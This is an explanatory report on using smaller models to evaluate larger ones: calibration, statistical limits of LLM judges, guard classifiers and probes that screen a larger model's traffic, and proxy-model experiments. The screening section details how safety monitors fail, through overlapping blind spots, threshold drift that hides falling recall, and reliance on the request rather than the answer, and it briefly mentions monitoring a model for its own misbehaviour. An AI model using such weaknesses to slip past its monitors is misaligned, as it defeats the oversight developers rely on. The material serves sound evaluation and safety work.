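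*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found base models less useful than Tan and colleagues did. In tests on five Qwen3 models, the base model's confidence did worse than self-consistency, which means asking the target the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree. Tan and colleagues had used two of the five datasets, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the whole difference. The results may also differ because the Qwen3 models reason before they answer, while Tan and colleagues tested mostly short factual answers.

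### Comparing the confidence of unequal models

A larger model can seem better at judging how likely its answers are to be right when it is only more accurate. Suppose a small model and a large one both state 90% confidence in every answer, and the small one gets 60% of the questions right while the large one gets 80%. The small model's calibration error is 0.30 and the large model's is 0.10, although neither model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

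*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to remove this advantage. One is to compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Another is to weight the large model's answers so that its accuracy matches the small model's. In the example, each right answer would count as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as 2, which lowers the large model's accuracy to 60% and raises its calibration error to 0.30.

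Yang and colleagues compared small and large versions of three open model families on five datasets. After they controlled for accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated came out worse in up to 53% of comparisons, depending on the method and on how they measured confidence. In some settings, no rankings reversed. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also suggests that larger models are better calibrated mostly because they are more accurate. An evaluator who finds a target better calibrated than a small reference model should check whether the difference remains after matching the two for accuracy.

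### What grading errors do to a score

An evaluator who needs a score for the target, not just a list of doubtful answers, can have the smaller model grade each answer separately. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes both this kind of grading and head-to-head comparison, the method judges use in rankings with an anchor. It warns that separate grades may miss small differences and may shift if the judge changes.

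Let *b* be the target's true accuracy, *p* the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and *q* the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. The share of answers that pass is

$$\text{pass rate} = bp + (1-b)(1-q)$$

Say the judge is right 80% of the time about both right and wrong answers, so that *p* and *q* are both 0.8. Two models with true accuracies of 90% and 92% then get these pass rates:

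| Target | True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 72.0% | 2.0% | 74.0% |
| Model B | 92% | 73.6% | 1.6% | 75.2% |
| Model B, if the judge accepts only 78% of its right answers | 92% | 71.8% | 1.6% | 73.4% |

In the first two rows, the order is correct but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.2, so it takes more answers to detect. If people graded the answers without error, the evaluator would need about 2,530 answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm, assuming the models answered separate sets of questions. With this judge, she would need about 16,300 per model, which may be affordable because the judge's grades are cheap.

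In the third row, the judge accepts a slightly smaller share of model B's right answers than of model A's, so model B gets the lower score even though it is the better model. Having the models answer more questions doesn't correct this. The order reverses once the judge accepts less than 78.7% of model B's right answers, only 1.3 points below its rate for model A.

The errors can also raise a score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates targets below a certain accuracy and underrates those above it. For a judge with *p* and *q* of 0.8, the dividing line is 50%, so it would pass 38% of the answers from a target with a true accuracy of 30%.

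An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$b = \frac{\text{pass rate} + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

For model A, this gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%. But if she uses the same rates for model B in the third row, she gets 88.9%, and model B still appears worse. The correction works only if she knows the judge's error rates for each target. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two rates in its estimate of the target's accuracy, and one version of its method lets them vary between groups of answers. According to the paper, most existing evaluations treat the judge's grades as the truth or correct them by rule of thumb.

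### Why a better model can get a lower grade

A judge may reject more of a stronger model's right answers than a weaker model's because it fails to recognize them as right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that in one simple case the judge ranks models in the reverse order of their accuracy. In that case, each question has two options, the judge accepts only answers that match its own, and every model being judged gets right all the questions that the judge gets right.

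Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more. The judge rejects the extra 10 because it chose the other option, and accepts the 10 that both got wrong, so model A's pass rate is 90%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 12 more, so its pass rate is 88%, and a perfect model's would be 80%.

Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, since a stronger model sometimes misses a question that a weaker one gets right. But the ranking can still be badly wrong. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on MMLU, as the answer key to rank the ten models that were best on that test in July 2024. The resulting order was very different from the true one, though not fully reversed.

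A judge that agrees closely with people overall can still misjudge the gap between two models. If its grades are correct 99% of the time, its errors could all lower one model's score by a point and raise another's by a point. Two models that are 2 points apart could then look equal, and leading models often differ by less than that.

### How many human grades a judge can save

If the judge's grades aren't reliable on their own, the evaluator can correct them with a smaller number of human grades, much as AIPW corrects its predictions with the target's actual results. Suppose a judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. People grade a random 500 of them and pass 90%, but the judge passed only 75% of those 500. The judge was about 15 points too strict, so the corrected score is 89%. The best estimate is a weighted average of this 89% and the 90% from the human grades alone.

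Correcting the judge in this way removes the bias on average, but the estimate still varies with the random sample. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much the judge's grades can reduce that variation. If the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, the evaluator gets the same precision as if she had multiplied her human grades by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones for that target. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, so 750 human grades would do the work of 1,000.

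Their main theorem is that this factor can't be greater than 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the target, so the judge can at best halve the number of human grades needed. The theorem covers any unbiased correction method. It assumes that every grade is either "right" or "wrong", that people grade a random sample of the answers, and that their grades are correct. A slightly weaker version applies when the judge gives scores on a continuous scale.

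To see where the limit comes from, suppose the target gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches every wrong answer, so that all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. It then rejects 200 answers, half of them right, so the evaluator can't tell from a rejection alone whether an answer is wrong. The factor in this case is 1.8, and it approaches 2 as the target's accuracy approaches 100%.

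Few judges make mistakes in a pattern this favorable. The judge in the earlier table has a factor of only about 1.2 for model A. To tell the 90% model from the 92% one, the evaluator needed about 2,530 human grades per model without a judge. She would need about 2,130 with that judge and about 1,390 with the best judge the theorem allows.

A judge can save much more human grading when it is more accurate than the target. For a target with 60% accuracy, a judge that correctly identifies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones would reduce the number of human grades needed by a factor of about 5. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, Dorner and colleagues found reductions above a factor of 2 only when leading models judged much weaker ones. When a small model judges a larger one, the judge is usually the weaker model. Halving the human work may still be worthwhile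 if each grade takes an expert an hour.

### Shared errors and similar models

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the target will accept those mistakes, and models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second comparison, using a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

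Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different makers. An evaluator can therefore reduce but not eliminate the problem by choosing a judge from a different family.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own company. This way of marking is a severe test, because a judge that reads an answer and its reasoning might recognise that the answer is right even if it would have answered differently.

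Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. Nine open models graded the written answers of 39 models to about 8,700 questions from MMLU-Pro, without a key. To measure how similar each judge was to each target, the researchers compared their choices on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The measure is

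$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two unrelated models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

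Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be due to accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

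Small judges had the worst results. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the target model was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges under 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. The small judges' scores also depended less on the target's accuracy. The study can't show why similar models got higher scores. A judge may give higher scores to reasoning like its own, or it may accept wrong answers because it would have made the same mistake.

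Some judging errors don't come from a lack of knowledge, so a larger model may make them too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers that cite an authority. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to score answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far larger commercial model, were both highly susceptible to several of them.

A common way to save money is to use a cheaper judge first and send only its low-confidence cases to a better one, but this helps less when both judges make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of the decision models had made with high confidence, even when set to reason for longer. Those errors would never be sent to the second judge,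 which would usually have repeated them anyway. The paper found only small gains from combining the two kinds of judge.

### Giving the judge something to check against

With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether the target's answer matches it, which is much easier than solving the problem. Its grades can therefore be right far more often than its own answers would be. If they are right more often than the target's answers, the twofold limit no longer applies. Experts have to write the reference answers, but the same set can be used for every target, whereas human grades of one model's answers can't be reused for the next.

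Reference answers don't always make up for a weak judge. Ashley and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a rubric and any reference answers the datasets included, and had it grade answers from eleven models. They suspect the judge still wasn't capable enough to grade SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, where two correct programs may look nothing alike. They also found the judge separated the models better when they gave it all eleven answers to a question at once than when it graded each one alone.

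A rubric lists what a judge should look for when there is no single right answer, but judges may apply it differently from people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges tended to give lower marks than the human raters. Possible causes include applying the rubric too literally, a tendency to avoid the top marks, and the raters' unwritten conventions, but the data couldn't separate them.

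On some tasks, a judge can check an answer directly, such as by running a program against a set of tests or looking up a quotation in its source. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews systems that grade with explicit checks like these instead of by reading alone. When a small model runs a good set of tests, the grade depends more on the tests than on whether the model could have written the program. If the tests are incomplete, wrong programs will pass however large the judge is.

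Developers can also train small models specifically to judge answers. *FairJudge* (2026) trains models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on examples in which the order, length or formatting of the answers changes but the meaning doesn't. The aim is to make the judge ignore those features. Such training targets biases of style and can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

For matters of taste, a small sample of human opinions can correct a cheap judge's scores. In *SLMEval*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ranked models by the advice they wrote for users of a to-do list app, using as the judge a compressed version of Llama 3.1 that runs on a laptop. They collected 360 human comparisons for each of two tasks, used a sample of such comparisons to give each model a weight, and multiplied the judge's scores by those weights. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.48 and 0.57 with human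 opinion, compared with 0.41 and −0.55 for a well-known method that uses GPT-4 as the judge. These results probably overstate how good the small judge is. The weights came from people's opinions of the same models, so the rankings would have agreed with people to some extent even if the judge's scores were useless. On a public dataset of paired answers, the method was right 58.8% of the time, while the best GPT-4 method was right 62.5% of the time at about 30 times the cost.

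*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) measured how much correcting a judge's biases helps it find the best few items on a list. With 120 comparisons, an uncorrected Llama judge found 50% of the top items. Correcting its biases raised this to 61%, and choosing the comparisons more carefully as well raised it to 82%. A leading commercial model found all of them for about 42 cents. The paper concludes that a corrected cheap judge is better value for most of the list, but that the commercial model is worth its price for the last few items.

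Kim and colleagues advise evaluators to check the judge against the truth separately for each target. For two very close models, this can take more work than not using a judge at all. To detect that a judge accepts 80% of one model's right answers and 78% of another's, people would need to check about 5,100 right answers from each. An evaluator could compare the two models directly with 2,530 human grades each. A small judge is safer when the models are further apart. If their true accuracies were 80% and 90%, the judge in the example would rank them in the wrong order only if it accepted less than about 73% of the better model's right answers, instead of 80%.

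## What can a small classifier catch in a larger model's traffic?

A small classifier can catch most harmful messages of the kinds it has learned to recognise, and it uses little enough compute to run on every message. But harmful messages are rare, so nearly all the messages it flags are harmless, and a larger model or a person has to sort through them. A classifier that works well on one model's answers may work badly on the next model's.

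Classifying traffic is easier than grading in one respect, because it doesn't require judging whether an answer is right. A classifier can often identify a conversation about dangerous viruses without any knowledge of virology.

### How a screen works

Developers call this kind of classifier a guard model. It scores each request or answer by how likely it is to be harmful. Messages that score below a threshold go through, and the system blocks the rest or sends them to a second stage, which may be a larger model or a human reviewer.

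Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, is an early example of such a classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of three, to keep running costs down. They fine-tuned it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 requests and answers that Meta's own testers had labelled as safe or unsafe. The first word of the model's output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and its probability for "unsafe" serves as the score.

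### Why most alarms are false

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a screen flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful messages are. If a share *h* of all messages is harmful, and the screen has recall *r* and flags a share *f* of harmless messages, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rh}{rh + f(1-h)}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful. A small model screens all of them, and a larger model checks the ones it flags:

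| Stage | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage (90% recall, 1% false alarms) | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages (second stage: 95% recall, 2% false alarms) | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

At two minutes per flagged message, a person would need about 336 hours to check the first stage's output and less than 10 hours to check what remains after the second stage.

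The ten harmful messages that the first stage missed never reach the second, so developers usually accept more false alarms at the first stage to get higher recall. With a lower threshold, the first stage might catch 98% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The two stages together would then catch 93 harmful messages instead of 86. But they would also flag 1,000 harmless ones, and the larger model would process five times as many messages.

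Test sets can hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful messages than real traffic does. About 48% of the requests in Llama Guard's dataset were unsafe. On a test set that is half harmful, the first stage in the table would have a precision of 99%.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The figures in the table hold only if the stages' errors are independent, so that a message the first stage gets wrong is no more likely than any other to mislead the second. That assumption is optimistic because the harmless messages that reach the second stage are the ones that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of these instead of 2%, about 2,000 harmless messages remain and precision falls from 30% to 4%.

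Shared blind spots for harmful messages do damage when a developer relies on one model to catch what the other misses. Suppose both models read everything, the first misses ten of the 100 harmful messages, the second misses five, and the system blocks a message if either flags it. Together they would miss one harmful message in 200 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if their blind spots fully overlapped. Overlap doesn't lower the number of harmful messages that both models flag when the second reads only what the first has flagged. If the second model's five misses are all among the first's ten, it catches all 90 of the harmful messages it receives.

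Blind spots also make it easier for the same user to get through repeatedly. If the two-stage system's errors were independent, a user who sent five harmful messages would get all five through about once in 16,000 tries. But if all five are of a kind that neither stage recognises, they could get through every time.

### Screens in use

Anthropic uses screens against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company described a version that it had improved to reduce false alarms. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later designs. They paid testers to look for serious failures, meaning a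 single approach that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Design | Added cost (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
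| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

In the third design, the first classifier is about a third the size of the second and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. If the first uses 1 unit of compute per message and the second uses 3, screening uses an average of 1.3 units per message, compared with 3 if the second classifier checked every message. Newer models and more efficient software account for the rest of the reduction.

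Most of the remaining computation happens in the first stage, so the fourth design replaces that stage with a probe. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from the larger model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing text. The larger model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. Outsiders can't build a probe for a closed model because they don't have access to its activations.

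The probe also reduces the problem of shared errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, its scores correlated less with the small classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

The final design clearly uses less compute, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they also measured a rate of only 0.073% for the previous generation, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one. The last three designs had two, five and one failures, too few to tell their failure rates apart. Nobody knows how many harmful messages the production traffic contained, so the final design's recall there is unknown. If the traffic contained 100 per million, as in the example,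 at least 400 of the 500 refusals per million would be false alarms.

*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on a product that can browse the web and run programs, describes a two-stage system. A small classifier first decides whether a message is about biology. If it is, a larger reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. The first stage had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. About a quarter of the messages it flagged were therefore not about biology, but these errors only gave the second stage more messages to check. The second stage had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%. Multiplying the two recalls would give a misleading figure for the whole system, because OpenAI tested the first stage on messages resembling ordinary traffic and the second on deliberately difficult cases.

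Other developers can build a second stage from open models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. They take a written policy and a message as input and reason about whether the message violates the policy, so developers can change the policy without retraining the model. In an internal test, a model got credit for a message only if it classified the message correctly under several policies at once. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the smaller model scored 43.6% and the larger one 46.3%. GPT-5 Thinking, a commercial model, scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal safety model scored 52.2%.

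On this task, small models specialised for screening did about as well as a general model that OpenAI describes as larger. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better still. It also considers gpt-oss-safeguard too slow and expensive to run on all content. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what its internal safety model reviews. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches.

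### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, developers run the classifier on labelled messages and choose the score that gives the error rate they want. OpenAI required its biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. Anthropic chose thresholds at which its classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its threshold minimises a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms.

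A low false-alarm rate is hard to set precisely. If a developer has 10,000 harmless messages and wants a rate of 0.1%, the ten highest-scoring messages determine the threshold. By chance alone, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Some systems use two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the rest, about 8% of inputs, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

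### Why thresholds drift

A threshold gives the intended error rates only while the scores keep the same distribution. Suppose the scores of harmless answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful answers follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 3.6. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms and 90% recall. If a new version of the larger model writes in a style that raises the scores of harmless answers by 0.5, false alarms rise from 1% to 3.4%. If the new style lowers the scores of harmful answers by 0.5, recall falls to 78%.

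Developers would notice the first change quickly, because the number of flagged messages would more than triple. The second would be very hard to notice, because in the earlier example the number would fall only from about 10,090 to about 10,078. Labelling a random sample of traffic wouldn't help much, since 10,000 messages would contain one harmful message on average. To measure recall, developers need a separate set of harmful examples that resemble what the current model writes.

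A classifier's results depend on the type of traffic it sees. At Anthropic's thresholds, the first two designs in the table both flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but in production they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Llama Guard's average precision across all levels of recall was 0.945 on its own test requests and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests. The two sets define harm differently, which accounts for some of the gap. After further training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

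New tasks can change the length of messages as well as their content. Some screens check a text passage by passage and flag the whole text if any passage scores too high. If each harmless passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a harmless text of 100 passages has about a 1% chance of being flagged. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Training on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much, so they redesigned the probe instead.

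### Do the scores match real probabilities?

Guard models' scores are often poor estimates of the chance that a message is harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. Most were overconfident, and the lowest average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers.

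The error also depended on which model had written the answers. Liu and colleagues compared answers from ten models to requests designed to get around safety training:

| Guard model | Lowest calibration error | Highest calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% (answers from Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |
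| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's answers adapt poorly to other models' answers. Meta trained Llama Guard on answers from its own Llama models, which fits its low error on Llama 2. But WildGuard's training data came from a more varied set of models, and its error still varied widely. Some of the variation may be noise, since two other guards got perfect scores on Qwen's answers, which suggests the test had few of those answers.

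A poorly calibrated classifier can still work as a screen, because a single threshold only requires harmful messages to score higher than harmless ones. WildGuard classified most of the adversarial requests correctly despite a calibration error of 34.9%. Calibration matters more in a system with two thresholds, where a confident mistake never reaches the larger model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore also counts the mistakes that guards make with more than 90% confidence. It found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model, which had an average calibration error of 8.75%.

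Even perfect calibration on a test set wouldn't carry over to real traffic. Suppose half the test messages are harmful, and 90% of those that score 90% are harmful. That score multiplies the odds of harm by nine. If only one real message in 10,000 is harmful, a message with that score has less than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

Adjusting the scores afterwards helps only sometimes. When Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which evens out overconfident probabilities, it lowered Llama Guard's average error on answers from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Another approach uses a second model to estimate whether the guard's verdict is right, but the best such combination in *CorrectGuard* (2026) still had a calibration error of about 21% on new datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) argues that calibration generally worsens faster than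 accuracy when the data change. If so, confidence scores would be least reliable just after a developer releases a new model or product.

### When the larger model writes something the screen can't follow

A much stronger model may write long programs, specialist arguments or text in languages that a small classifier handles poorly. The classifier may then fail to distinguish a harmful answer from any other technical text. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may misjudge text on subjects outside its training data, and they fine-tuned it only on English.

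Some guards also seem to rely heavily on the request when judging the answer. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard real requests followed by a blank answer, which should always count as safe. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% when the request was safe but only 16% to 29% when it was unsafe. A guard like this may catch many harmful answers without assessing their content, because harmful answers usually follow harmful requests. It would be less useful when a model gives a harmful answer to a harmless request.

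A probe may partly avoid the problem because it uses the stronger model's processing of the text. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. The other remedy is a more capable monitor, which costs more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company still uses classifiers with its most capable public model, but it also monitors all the model's tool use, at "significant compute cost", for signs that the model itself is misbehaving.

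## Do experiments on small models predict how larger ones behave?

Small models predict fairly well which training datasets will produce better large models, at least when the large models have about a billion parameters. Forecasts of particular abilities fail more often. A small model can show that a safety problem is possible, but there is little evidence that it can show how often the problem would occur in a much larger model.

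A small model used in a trial run for a larger one is called a proxy model. The trial may test a new dataset, for example, or a round of fine-tuning. If the larger model doesn't exist yet, the developer can still change plans before paying for it.

Experimenting on small models saves a lot of compute. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and developers usually train larger models on more text, so doubling a model's size roughly quadruples the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one training run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

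### Choosing training data

The most thorough tests of whether small models predict the behaviour of larger ones compare training datasets. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They ranked the datasets by the models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they then checked whether the one that scored higher with small models also scored higher at 1 billion parameters.

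Experiments on models with 150 million parameters identified the right dataset about 80% of the time, or about 0.6 on the tau scale used for anchors, with roughly 2% of the compute. Some of the errors were probably between datasets that performed almost equally well. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated a 1-billion-parameter run with a different seed, scores on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

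Ranking datasets at one small size can't show that one will overtake another at a larger size. Extending a trend from several small sizes could in principle show this, but Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing it, and none gave better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute.

Nezhurina and colleagues trained open reference models on nine datasets at four sizes. Most of the datasets kept the same ranking from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, but MixtureVitae, which is made mostly from permissively licensed text, overtook others. It ranked near the bottom at the smallest size. At the largest, it averaged 0.56 over 11 tests, almost level with the 0.57 of FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded set of educational web pages.

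Two tests account for nearly all of that rise. MixtureVitae scored 0.39 on MMLU and 0.49 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.26 and 0.21 for FineWeb-Edu. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59. MixtureVitae contains a lot of reasoning and instruction material, which seems to help on those two tests, but only once a model is large enough to do better than guessing. A developer who relied on the smallest models would have dropped MixtureVitae. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on how much she cares about those two tests.

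### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

The ranking of datasets can also change with the learning rate, even when model size stays the same. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves a model's weights. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on DCLM, a widely used web dataset, and on a version of DCLM with more of the repetition removed. DCLM produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with less repetition did at a slightly higher one.

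Developers normally tune the learning rate and other settings to suit the dataset they have chosen, so Wang and colleagues argue that a trial should predict which dataset will be best after tuning. Giving every dataset the same settings favours the datasets that those settings happen to suit.

They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on validation text (text kept out of training) by about

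$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{train}}^{T}\,H\,\nabla\ell_{\text{train}}$$

The first-order term, on the left, measures how closely the direction in which the training data moves the weights matches the direction that would lower the loss on the validation text. The second-order term depends on *H*, the curvature of the validation loss. If the loss curves upwards along the step, a long step lowers it by less than the first-order term predicts, and may go past the lowest point to where the loss rises again.

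Halving the learning rate halves the first-order term but quarters the second-order one. Suppose dataset A has an agreement of 1.0 and a curvature of 8, while dataset B has 0.8 and 2:

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0079 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.060 | −0.070 | B |

Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets at a very low learning rate closely matches the ranking after full tuning, and that it changes little with model size. They recommend training small proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

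To test this, they ranked 23 datasets with the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and compared that ranking with one from 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, each tuned to its dataset. With a very low learning rate for the GPT-2 proxy, the rank correlation was above 0.95. In a similar test with three proxies and a larger GPT-2 as the target, the correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates under 0.0001.

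If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.95 means that about 90% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.75 means about 78%. Magnusson and colleagues found a figure close to 78% with ordinary settings, though they didn't tune their large models to each dataset. With standard learning rates, a team that took only the few datasets the proxy model ranked highest could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available, or a perplexity more than 28% higher.

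The remedy has been tested only over a narrow range of model sizes. The largest target had eight times as many parameters as the GPT-2 proxy, and some open models have several hundred times as many as that target. Wang and colleagues prove that low learning rates preserve the order of datasets, but the proof covers a much simpler kind of model. A proxy trained at such a low learning rate is also a poor model, so its loss is useful for ranking datasets but not for predicting how well the large model will perform.

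### Extending a curve

To forecast how good a large model will be, researchers train models of several sizes, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. A common formula is

$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *C* is the training compute and *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute was used. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.

Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. These losses fit a curve with a floor of 2.0, where the distance to the floor shrinks by 20% at each step. They also fit a curve with a floor of 1.8 almost perfectly, with the distance shrinking by about 16%. The two curves differ by at most 0.004 at the three measured points, but by 0.02 at a hundred times the largest model's compute and by 0.08 at a million times.

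Lourie and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they fitted curves to independent samples of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. This uncertainty also affected a comparison of two model designs that differed in where they placed a component called normalization. One design was better at every size tested, but the extended curves eventually crossed only if each design had its own floor rather than a shared one. They chose the design that did better at the tested sizes, which was also easier to tune and is now standard.

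The small models also have to be well trained, which takes more tuning than researchers usually do. Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of randomly chosen settings at each model size. With 4 settings, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw a clear but imprecise one, and it was accurate only with 256.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings at each size therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small model will often look worse than it should, which makes the curve of loss against model size too steep.

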